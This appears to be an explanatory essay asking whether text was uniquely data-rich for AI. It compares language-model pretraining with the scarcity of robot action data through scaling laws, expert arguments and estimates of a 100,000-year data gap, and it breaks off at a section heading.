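# Was language a uniquely data-rich domain for AI?

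## What does it mean to say that language was uniquely data-rich?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gained most of their abilities from text that people had written for other purposes, such as books, web pages, computer code and forum arguments. Some researchers regard this as luck that other fields can't expect to share. Nobody kept a comparable record of how hands move or what happens in laboratories, so on this view machines that do physical work or run experiments will improve more slowly than machines that write. Whether that follows depends on how these programs learn and what exactly the text supplied.

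### Training on examples

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers feed it an input, compare its output with the correct output, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference. Then they repeat this with the next example. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) reduces the requirement to either many examples of something done correctly or enough knowledge of what "correct" looks like to score an attempt.

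Plain writing meets this requirement with no extra work. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, but for simplicity this example counts each word and the full stop as one token each, which gives eleven tokens for "The cook poured water from the jug into the glass." The model receives the first token and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Then it does the same with the first two tokens, and so on.

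| Input | Correct next token | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The | cook | which words can follow "the" |
| The cook | poured | what cooks do |
| The cook poured | water | what people pour |
| The cook poured water from the jug into the | glass | where poured water ends up |

One short sentence yields ten examples, and nobody had to label them, because the correct answer is always the word the writer put next. Predicting "glass" in the last row takes a little knowledge of both grammar and jugs, which may help explain why this exercise teaches so much.

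The loss measures the error on each prediction exactly. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave "glass" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, by the calculation in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026).

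Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains a model to predict the next token across a broad body of text. Post-training then fits the model to particular tasks, using smaller, targeted data or trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, described reinforcement learning to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). In his description, the model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is the training signal for every step. An automatic procedure that checks whether an answer is right is called a verifier.

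Sutskever also noted that nobody had to choose the data for pretraining, since the answer was "everything". In reinforcement learning, people must decide which tasks to build, and each long attempt yields only a little learning. Even so, heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, describes recent gains as coming increasingly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The argument about data-richness mainly concerns pretraining, so this shift is one reason to doubt that it settles as much as it once did.

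### Why the supply of data matters

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data, computing power or model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L is the loss, C is whichever resource the engineers are increasing, L∞ is a floor that no amount of C removes, and A and α are positive constants fitted to experiments. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor as C grows, and in many language-model experiments it is small. If α were 0.1, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much of the resource, compared with four times as much if α were 0.5. When the resource is data, steady progress means multiplying the amount of data again and again, which is practical only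 if somebody has already produced it.

A second version keeps data and model size apart. It goes by the name Chinchilla, after a 2022 project by Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. As N grows without limit, the middle term vanishes but B/D^β stays the same, so more hardware cannot remove it. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases. Since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, a hundred times the computing power calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had earlier recommended putting most of the extra computing power into parameters. According to *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), later work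 traced most of that disagreement to how each group counted parameters and computation and to the settings of the training procedure. The shape of the curve is better established than the values of its exponents.

Even the Chinchilla formula is too optimistic for a field that is short of data. Bryant and Liu point out that it was fitted where data was plentiful and the model trained on each token only once. With little data, a large network starts to memorise its examples and does worse on new ones. Their replacement formula counts unique and repeated examples separately and adds a term for this effect. It implies that, for any fixed dataset, the best achievable result gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited computing power. In their test on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, this happened at around 250,000 parameters. The formula predicted unseen training runs better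 than its rivals in 16 of 18 comparisons. Their own experiments were small, so the turning point for a large robot model is unknown, but the effect would limit how far larger models can make up for missing data.

### The argument

Put as a chain of premises, the case runs as follows.

1. Scaling produces broad ability only when the data is large and varied. (Fact for language; for robots an extrapolation with some support.)
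2. A huge stock of text existed before anyone wanted to train on it, and copying it cost almost nothing. (Fact.)
3. Robotics, laboratory science and other physical domains have no such stock. (Fact, as of late 2026.)
4. Making one takes machines, people and time in the physical world. (Fact about present methods; a forecast about future ones.)
5. Physical capability will therefore lag behind capability in language. (Forecast.)

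Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) write in *Teach and Grow* that text, code and books were ready-made, whereas the data a robot learns from (observations paired with actions and their physical consequences) does not exist until a robot or a simulator runs. That data also has to cover many physical conditions. An object's position, the camera angle, the clutter, the material and the robot's body can all vary, and ten settings of each would make 100,000 combinations. Their method avoids retraining, so they have a motive to stress how demanding retraining is, but researchers who are trying to train large robot models report the same shortage. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) reports that web collections of images and video are several orders of magnitude larger than those of robot action data, and *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) says that robotics "does not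 yet have its internet".

Data is also scarce outside robotics. Bryant and Liu observe that a model of a physical system may need a computationally intensive numerical simulation for every training example, and that medical-imaging models need labels from experts. Language pretraining was an exception in machine learning because it had abundant data.

The claim that robots obey the same scaling rules is the weakest of the supposedly factual steps. The Shanghai team cite a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computing power. They also warn that the standard reasoning assumes that every unit of data is equally informative, that computing power is the only cost and that lower loss means a better model. Robot data fits none of these assumptions well. Successive recordings are similar, so a large dataset can act like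 a small one repeated. Collecting them requires robots and operators as well as computing power. In one set of manipulation experiments, the version of the model with the lowest loss did significantly worse at the task than the version with the highest success rate. More data improves robot performance, but nobody has established how quickly.

People now associate this argument with Ilya Sutskever's description of pretraining data as "the fossil fuel of AI". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported the phrase from his talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He was comparing the data to a deposit that somebody else laid down and AI has used, and which is running out because there is only one internet. His subject was the end of pretraining, and the reports of the talk do not have him comparing language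 with robotics. The comparison still fits the wider argument, since a field that never had such a stock of data is worse off than one whose stock is running low. It also leaves room for alternatives. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) reports his suggestions that AI could generate new data itself, or could compare several answers before choosing one.

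For robots, the best-known advocate is Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions how soon. He forecasts that robots will not gain real-world skills as fast as chatbots gained fluency. The Robot Report contrasts this with the expectation of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang that humanoid robots will be replacing factory workers or serving as butlers within a few years. The dispute is therefore about speed, and the conclusion as it is usually worded would be true whether robots lagged by three years or thirty.

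The strongest reply is that, although no robot dataset of comparable size exists, robots don't need one because other data can substitute for part of it. That data could be human and internet video, simulation, or the output of models that predict how a scene will change. Some evidence already supports this. The Shanghai team notes that 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase of π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, and the model still controlled such robots in homes that were absent from its training data.

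### Five ways to be data-rich

Much of the disagreement over substitutes arises because people use "data-rich" for several properties. Language happened to have most of them, while a substitute may have two or three.

*Volume* is the number of examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from about 300 billion tokens, and Potter puts the largest current models at tens of trillions. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, whereas the largest robot dataset he knew of contained roughly one year of recordings.

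*Variety* is how much the examples differ, and a large dataset can have little of it. Goldberg points out that thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but a robot that welds the same car seam all day generates very little new data. The Shanghai team describe an experiment with handheld grippers in which success in unfamiliar places rose with the number of different environments and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in places already covered stopped helping past a threshold. Web text is varied without anyone planning it, because millions of people wrote it about whatever was on their minds.

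Language data also had a low *cost per example*. Writers bore the cost of producing the web's text, so a developer pays only to copy and filter it. Robot data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records its movements. Every hour of teleoperation occupies a robot and an operator. The DROID project needed 50 collectors at 13 institutions to gather 76,000 recordings in a year, or about 1,500 per collector. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of their recordings are useful.

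The easiest property to overlook is whether the data contains the output the model must produce. A language model is trained on words and outputs words. A robot pouring water must output joint movements, and a million sentences about cooks and jugs contain none. A film of a cook pouring comes closer, but it lacks action labels, which record the movement or motor command at each moment. A separate survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), notes that collections of captioned images leave out the robot's state, its commands, the forces and the timing. A robot model can still learn about objects from web data, although it needs robot data to learn how to move. Removing web data from π0.5's training hardly changed its performance on familiar household tasks, but the robot coped less well with kinds of object it had not met before.

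The last factor is *how easily answers can be checked*, which matters most for reinforcement learning. Language has no general advantage here. A computer can easily verify a sum or run a program's tests, but it has no comparable test for a good essay. Some physical tasks are easier to check than an essay. A robot can detect whether its gripper is holding something, and in one project, a system trained on more than 580,000 grasping attempts picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Pouring is somewhere in between because a camera can show whether the water reached the glass, but somebody has to refill the jug and wipe the table before the next attempt.

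## Is text valuable for its amount, or because people had already done the thinking?

Language is not especially data-rich by volume, because cameras record far more than people write. If volume had decided the order in which AI advanced, models that learn from video would probably have come first.

### Cameras produce more data than writers

The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, which develops models that learn from video. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* reports his figure that a competitive language model needs about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which is nearly all the freely available text on the internet. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his estimate that a person would need 400,000 years to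 read it. That works out to reading for nearly eight hours a day at 250 words a minute.

*AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, includes a calculation of how much data a child receives through vision. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, so two eyes deliver about two million bytes per second.

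$$2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s}\times 16{,}000\ \text{h}\times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h}\approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

A small child has therefore received about as many bytes as the largest language models. At the same data rate, 10¹⁴ bytes is about 30 minutes of YouTube uploads, according to TeamDay, so a year of uploads would hold about 17,500 times as much data as the text.

Counting bytes exaggerates video's lead, since consecutive frames are nearly the same. The settings in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University, allow a more conservative count. The project kept one frame per second, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and, in one version, cut it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 256 tokens per frame, so 30 trillion tokens would take about 33 million hours of video. People upload that much to YouTube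 in about six weeks.

LeCun concludes that AI cannot reach human level through text alone. His figures also rule out the idea that AI succeeded with text first because text was the larger supply of data.

### Text as a record of thought

"The cook poured water from the jug into the glass" describes a kitchen that may contain hundreds of objects. The writer has picked out four of them, named one action and noted where the water started and ended up, leaving out the colour of the walls and the reflections in the window because they don't matter. A recipe also puts the steps in order under a goal, and a repair manual links each fault to its cause. A model trained on such text gets data that people have already sorted in these ways, whereas a model trained on film of the same kitchen gets changing pixels and has to learn which of them belong to the jug.

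Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, builds *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) around this difference. He begins with how scientists choose theories. Many equations could describe a spring, but physicists accept Hooke's law, which makes the force proportional to the stretch, because it is simple and predicts well. By the same standard, if a simple algorithm such as next-token prediction produces humanlike mental abilities, the human mind probably learns by a similar algorithm.

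If the algorithm behind language models learns as people do, it should also learn from video, which is plentiful. That would be good news for robotics. But models that predict the next frames of a video have so far not gained abilities comparable to those of language models.

Levine offers a different explanation of the success with text. Language models may not have learned about the world as people do, and training on text may instead be "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People learned from experience how things behave, then wrote down some of what they had learned. A model can copy those results without the learning procedure that led to them. If so, success with text is poor evidence that prediction will work equally well on video, where nobody has put the results into the data.

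The argument fits the facts, but it rests on one comparison, and text and video differ in other ways that could also explain the gap. The word "copy" can mislead too. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that predicting a text is sometimes much harder than writing it. For example, a writer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the two factors. This takes one multiplication, but predicting the factors from the product is far harder. So even if language models get their ability from human thought, the writers' ability need not limit theirs.

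### Words are easier to predict than pictures

LeCun gives a rival explanation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika. He recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years before being surprised that such a simple method worked so well for text. He explains that nobody can be sure which word comes next, but the number of words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 50,000 probabilities. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each of three colours, has more than 10^360,000 possible versions, too many for a model to list a probability for each.

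A model predicting a film of the cook is judged on every ripple in the glass, even though many different ripples are equally likely. The Next Web describes the resulting prediction as a blurry average. LeCun's remedy is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), in which a model learns an abstract description of a scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, and makes its predictions in that form. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that his company's V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in video.

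If LeCun is right, a better training method will let models learn much more from video, and the advantage of text is temporary. On Levine's account, a better method might teach a model how objects move but still not teach it to reason, because video seldom shows why people act as they do. A model's ability to flag impossible events doesn't settle the question, because it tests physical expectations and not the kind of problem-solving that language models do.

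The explanations also overlap. A vocabulary is finite because people have already done the thinking needed to group countless different scenes under words such as "pour". A small set of symbols is also not enough on its own. Genomes use only four letters, so a model can easily assign probabilities to the next one, but no amount of DNA would teach it to plan a dinner. LeCun has identified something that made text usable, but Levine's account seems closer to explaining why it was so instructive.

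### The output has the same form as the data

Language would keep one advantage even if video were full of reasoning, because its data already has the form of the model's output.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, describes how pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. Byrnes argues that people have no such direct route from observation to action. When a person watches somebody else, their brain predicts sights and sounds, but when they act, it sends commands to their muscles, and no simple rule converts one into the other. A pretrained model also needs no motive to reproduce human text, whereas people imitate each other only when they want to. For example, someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a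 person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does.

He estimates that this kind of imitation accounts for 99% of the skill in a language model's output. To illustrate, he makes up probabilities that a model will write a correct proof for a hard math problem.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on human or AI ratings | 1% |
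| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 30% |

Pretraining raises the chance by 47 orders of magnitude, and everything afterwards raises it by about two and a half more. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 95% of the orders of magnitude, a little less than Byrnes's figure. The numbers are guesses, and he accepts that the rule may fail if reinforcement learning grows enough, which matters more now that developers get more of their gains from post-training. Byrnes is arguing that AI which learned without imitation would be more dangerous, but the mechanism he describes is also relevant to robots.

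A film of the cook doesn't give a robot this shortcut. It shows only indirectly how hard the fingers gripped the jug, and even a perfect record of the cook's muscle commands would not fit a robot with different joints. Movement commands are easy to convert into text. Tong and colleagues, for example, wrote navigation movements as strings of numbers and trained a model on them like any other text. But no web page contains the numbers for pouring from a jug.

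This also helps explain why language models became useful for programming before housework. Programmers work by typing, so the record of their work is the work itself. Teleoperation does the same for robots, because each recording contains the commands the robot must later output, but these recordings cost much more to collect.

LeCun's four-year-old also benefits from the match. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun mentions that eight-month-olds in highchairs throw their toys to the floor and watch them fall. What they see is paired with the movement that caused it. Uploaded video lacks this pairing, so a child's 10¹⁴ bytes are more useful for learning to act than the same number of bytes from YouTube.

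### Do vision and language models learn the same things?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains their suggestion that, as models grow and improve, their internal representations (the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input) converge on one structure, which reflects the world itself. They tested whether two models place the same items close together. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that if a vision model encodes two pictures similarly, a language model encodes their captions similarly. If human minds had shaped text into something that raw observation cannot supply, we might instead expect a model that learned only from images to organise the world differently from one that learned only from text.

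On this view, text and images are both partial records of the same world. That would count against Levine, because a large enough stock of video would also contain whatever a model learned from text.

The evidence now supports a narrower claim than the original one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence across whole datasets disappeared, but models still agreed on which items are closest to each other. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the earlier comparison had mixed up two things. In their tests, models also agreed on which items are related across a whole dataset, but agreed much less on how far apart they are. They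 found the same pattern when they compared video with text.

A stronger test is to alter one model using a representation from another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers took the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a given word and rotated it to fit a vision-language model. When they added it to the vision-language model's representation of one region of an image, the model named a different object there. The two models therefore not only store the concept in similar patterns but also use it in corresponding ways. However, the vision-language model had also learned from text, so this experiment can't show what images alone would teach.

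Much of this research starts from material that people have already sorted. Captions, for example, are sentences people wrote after deciding what mattered in a picture. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin used a language model's encodings of scene descriptions to predict activity in the higher visual cortex of people looking at those scenes. This could have worked because the encodings and the brain activity reflect the same world, or because text written by people contains the categories through which people see.

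*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with similar representations reasoned differently. Untrained networks with random parameters scored higher on similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the resemblance comes from the networks' shared design rather than from learning. Convergence weakens the idea that only text can teach a model what things there are and which resemble each other, but Levine's main claim is about problem-solving, which the convergence experiments barely test.

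### Training one model on both

Tong and colleagues came closer to a direct test because they trained their models from scratch, which excluded anything learned from earlier language training. They describe text as a "lossy compression of reality". Levine's argument implies that this loss is part of what makes text valuable, because people chose what to keep.

Their first comparison supports Levine's view. Adding 520 billion tokens of visual data to a training set of 520 billion tokens of text hardly changed how well the models predicted text. In separate runs, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved image generation. The team suspects this is partly because the image tests use written prompts, which a better language model handles better. Their default image encoder had also learned from captioned pictures, so the visual side of the experiment already contained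 some language.

The navigation experiments suggest the opposite. The model had to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement. Doubling its 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings improved its predictions, but adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead improved them more. Adding text also helped, though less than video did. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation recordings made up 1% of the mixture, or two billion tokens. Raw video evidently teaches a model how scenes change, and a small amount of data with action labels can be enough to connect that knowledge to movement.

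This is the best evidence in these experiments against the view that physical data must be collected in bulk, but the task was easy. The model only predicted views, and a separate search procedure tried candidate movements and chose among them. Moving a camera through a scene also involves no gripping or pushing, so learning robot manipulation from video is harder.

The team also measured how the best use of extra computing power differs between the two kinds of data. With D for the number of training tokens and C for computing power, they found:

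$$D_{\text{language}}\propto C^{0.53}\qquad D_{\text{vision}}\propto C^{0.63}$$

The difference compounds as models grow. From one billion to one trillion parameters, a model's need for visual data grows 51 times as much as its need for text. A design that activates only some of the parameters for each token halves the gap between the exponents for parameter growth. The measurements come from training runs far smaller than a trillion-parameter model would need, so the factor of 51 is a long extrapolation. Still, it is some reason to think that the amount of data matters. Text may have been enough partly because language needs less data, in which case the huge supply of video is less of an advantage than LeCun's comparison suggests.

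### What language leaves out

All of these arguments assume that a machine gets its intelligence mainly from data. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, rejects that assumption in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He argues that intelligence begins with a built-in capacity to model the world and predict the effects of one's actions. Mice learn to move and handle objects with no language and no large body of training data. Children do so before they can speak, and language then extends an ability they already have. This seems to conflict with LeCun's point that a child has received as many bytes as a language model, although both could be right if most of those bytes are repetitive.

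On this view, text records the results of human thought but not the mechanisms that produced them, so predicting text is not thinking. Tenenbaum separates knowing the rules of a language, which even small models handle well, from using language to reason about causes or other people. He cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models that accept images could name the colours of blocks in a picture but struggled to match people's judgements of whether the stack would fall. He also notes that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on a demanding high-school mathematics contest in December 2025 and under 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Both results are from older models, and uneven performance is weak evidence that a system able to win contests does not reason at all.

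His positive evidence is more interesting. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a program that reconstructs a scene of blocks in three dimensions and runs it forward in a rough physics simulator. Its judgements of stability closely matched people's without any training on that task. In a later experiment, Tenenbaum and three colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table, and the model translated each description into code for a simulation. The simulations were almost as good as the earlier program, which worked from pictures, at predicting people's guesses about which blocks would fall if someone bumped the table.

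Tenenbaum agrees with Levine that language models lack the procedure by which people learn about the world, but he proposes a different remedy. If a machine could start with a good model of physics, the lack of an "internet" of robot movement would matter much less. Mice show that this is possible in principle, although evolution had a very long time to prepare their brains. Tenenbaum acknowledges that engineers don't yet have a substitute for that preparation. In every domain where his approach predicts human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the world model themselves.

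## How large is the shortfall of robot data?

Engineers can't yet give machines the physical sense that mice evolved, so most of them teach robots from recorded examples. Their main tool is the vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and add a part that produces movement.

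### What a robot learns from

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical training example in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*. If a two-armed robot has to pour water from a jug into a glass, the input is three camera images, the written instruction and the robot's current state, such as its joint positions. The correct output is the next 50 movement commands. If each arm has seven joints and a gripper, one command contains 16 numbers. The model therefore has to predict 800 numbers, whereas a language model predicts a single token.

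The training rule is close to the one for language. Engineers at the robot maker Astribot give it in *Mind to Hand* (2025) as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\right]$$

Here o_t is what the robot senses at moment t, ℓ is the instruction, a_{t:t+H} is the sequence of commands that follows, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to those commands. Training raises the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the recordings. Engineers can also turn the commands into tokens, most often by dividing the range of each number into 256 steps and having the model predict the step. Robotics can therefore use the same training method as language models, but people still have to produce the commands used as training data.

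Most of them come from teleoperation. Operators controlled some of the robots in Wu's project with virtual-reality equipment. For others, they moved a pair of arms built like the robot's own, and the robot copied the movements while a computer recorded data from its cameras and motors. People then cut the videos into single actions and removed the motionless frames at each end, and a vision-language model wrote an instruction for each clip. For each task used to test the robots, operators recorded 150 attempts, slowing down whenever the robot touched an object, and the team kept the best 130.

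Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that eight hours of teleoperation yields eight hours of data. The equipment is a further expense. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, the roboticist Chris Paxton puts the price of a standard research arm at $30,000, although a simpler kit with four arms now costs about the same. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from Xiaomi's robotics team, reports that teleoperated data also tends to cover a narrow range of tasks and places.

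A recording is also more useful for some robot bodies than others. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, point out that two robots can move their hands the same distance and get different physical results because their grippers touch the object differently. A hand with more fingers may need a different grasp to lift a cup. Wu's team saw a likely example when Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model matched π0.5 on one robot but did worse on the other three. The team attributes this to how much of Nvidia's training data came from the first robot. Text doesn't have this problem because every language model can be trained on the same sentence.

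Many recordings also omit part of what happened. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Data Factory*, want records to include the forces, the object's physical properties and a measured outcome along with the images and commands. Even a failed attempt would then be useful, because the record would show why it failed. They conclude that good physical experience is scarcer than raw volume. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are building a facility in Abu Dhabi to produce such records. They have not yet measured how much more robots learn from such records.

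### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's editorial in *Science Robotics* (August 2025) puts the shortfall at 100,000 years. He adapted a comparison by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, and explains the steps in a podcast interview, Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025). Black's company had recorded 10,000 hours of teleoperation, which Goldberg rounds to one year, although a year has 8,760 hours. A person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read the training data of a large vision-language model. That is 120,000 years with the same rounding, which the editorial rounds again to 100,000.

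A separate calculation gives a similar result. Take 15 trillion tokens at three quarters of a word each, and a reader who gets through 250 words a minute and never stops:

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60\times 8{,}760}\approx 86{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Doubling the token count would double the estimate, so only its order of magnitude means much. Goldberg remarks that, at the then-current rate of collection, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized set of robot data. He doesn't expect it to take that long, and the rate has since changed.

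The growth since then has come mostly from recordings made by people. Xiaomi's team pretrained its model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers, then used about 7,200 hours from its own robots in post-training. The robotics company Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data, with no robot data in pretraining. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, puts the robot data used by leading systems at 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Physical Intelligence has said only that one newer model used "tens of thousands" of hours.

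| Training data | Source of the recordings | Hours | Years, nonstop | Ratio to 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | robots | 10,000 | 1.1 | 1 to 88,000 |
| LingBot-VLA (Wu and colleagues) | robots | 20,000 | 2.3 | 1 to 44,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, pretraining | people with handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 1 to 8,800 |
| GEN-1, pretraining (Generalist AI) | people | 500,000 | 57 | 1 to 1,800 |

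The gap has shrunk from a factor of about 100,000 to a little under 2,000 if recordings of people count, but it is still in the tens of thousands if only robot data counts. A dataset of a million hours (114 years) would bring the first figure below 1,000. Some collections are hard to classify. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* credits the data supplier Scale AI with more than 100,000 hours of "real-world robotics data" in a year, which could mean recordings of people or of robots.

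### Hours, frames or tokens?

Reading time depends as much on the reader's speed as on the content of the text. The comparison could understate the shortfall, because an hour of reading covers 15,000 words, which might explain photosynthesis or the causes of a war, while an hour of towel folding might contain thirty folds of similar towels. It could also overstate the shortfall, because each second of robot data contains several pictures and a long list of motor positions.

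Paxton used a different unit in It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He assumed that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame is worth one useful token, because robot frames are repetitive. One robot would then take about 6,300 years to match the two trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 2 language model. He multiplied by roughly ten to allow for downtime and wasted footage, and got 70,000 robot-years.

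One token per frame is a guess, and he notes that a real image becomes at least hundreds of tokens. At ten frames per second, GEN-1's half a million hours would contain 18 billion frames. At one token each, that is about 800 times less than 15 trillion tokens of text. At 256 tokens per frame, the rate in the Meta and New York University experiments on mixed training, it is 4.6 trillion tokens, or nearly a third of the text. So the same dataset falls short by a factor of about 3 in raw tokens, 800 in useful tokens and 1,500 in hours. The raw count surely overstates the useful information in robot data, but nobody has measured how much a frame holds.

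No one has shown that robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg suspects they need more. In his interview with Automated, he says that language is a one-dimensional sequence of words from a fixed list, whereas a robot has to turn a stream of images into simultaneous movements of many joints. On the other hand, a vision-language-action model starts with what its vision-language model learned from the web.

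*ScaleVLA* (2026) tests how much pretraining on web data helps robots. It kept the robot demonstrations fixed and enlarged the pretrained model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. With only five demonstrations per task, success on one set of simulated tasks rose from 39.4% to 77.4%. On a set of longer tasks, extra demonstrations kept helping even the largest model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* also warns that the benchmark tests much less than real-world use does. Still, the result shows that web data can replace some robot data, so it is hard to justify a target of as much robot data as language data.

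### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg proposes to close the gap by putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. He would combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", his term for methods based on geometry and physics. Inverse kinematics, for example, calculates the joint angles that will put a gripper in a chosen position, and motion planning finds a path there that avoids collisions. Engineers build these methods as separate modules, so they can test, repair or replace one without changing the rest. A robot made this way can become reliable enough at one job for a customer to pay for it. It then records data as it works, and the data improves its performance and helps it learn related jobs, a loop known as a data flywheel.

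Goldberg's best-known example is Waymo's robotaxis, which collect data on every trip, call on remote human operators in unfamiliar situations, and have moved on to skills such as merging on highways. His own company, Ambi Robotics, builds machines that sort packages, with a person helping when a machine drops one, which happens a few times an hour. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and gathered 22 robot-years of data, as much as five or six robots would record if they ran nonstop for those four years. Ambi has since used the data for stacking packages, which he considers a very different skill from sorting.

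Those 22 years far exceed the one-year dataset that he called the largest, but he was speaking of teleoperated data from general tasks. The difference shows that the total matters little without variety. A hundred million packages include many shapes and weights but no jugs or towels.

A robot that runs nonstop produces one robot-year of data a year, so 1,000 robots would need a century to record 100,000 years of data, and 10,000 would need ten years. If they worked a single eight-hour shift each day, it would take three times as long. But customers won't buy 10,000 general-purpose robots until the robots are useful, and on the data-first view the robots become useful only after the data exists. Goldberg's engineering solves this circular problem for one job at a time.

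The world has enough robots to produce far more data. Paxton notes that more than four million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2023. If each of them recorded around the clock, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about nine days. But companies save little of this data, according to Goldberg, and most of it would be as repetitive as the welding robot's.

The flywheel also starts first where mistakes do little harm. Goldberg told Automated that a warehouse can tolerate several percent of failed grasps because workers pick up dropped boxes at the end of the day. A dropped silicon wafer can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a home robot might spill hot soup on the person it is looking after. Homes offer the varied data that a general robot needs, but they are among the last places where an unreliable robot is acceptable.

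Levine also expects what the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* calls a "self-improvement flywheel". He and Goldberg agree that working robots will eventually supply much of the data, but they disagree about how capable the first ones must be. Physical Intelligence is pursuing general models, while Ambi began with a single job.

### Does more robot data make better robots?

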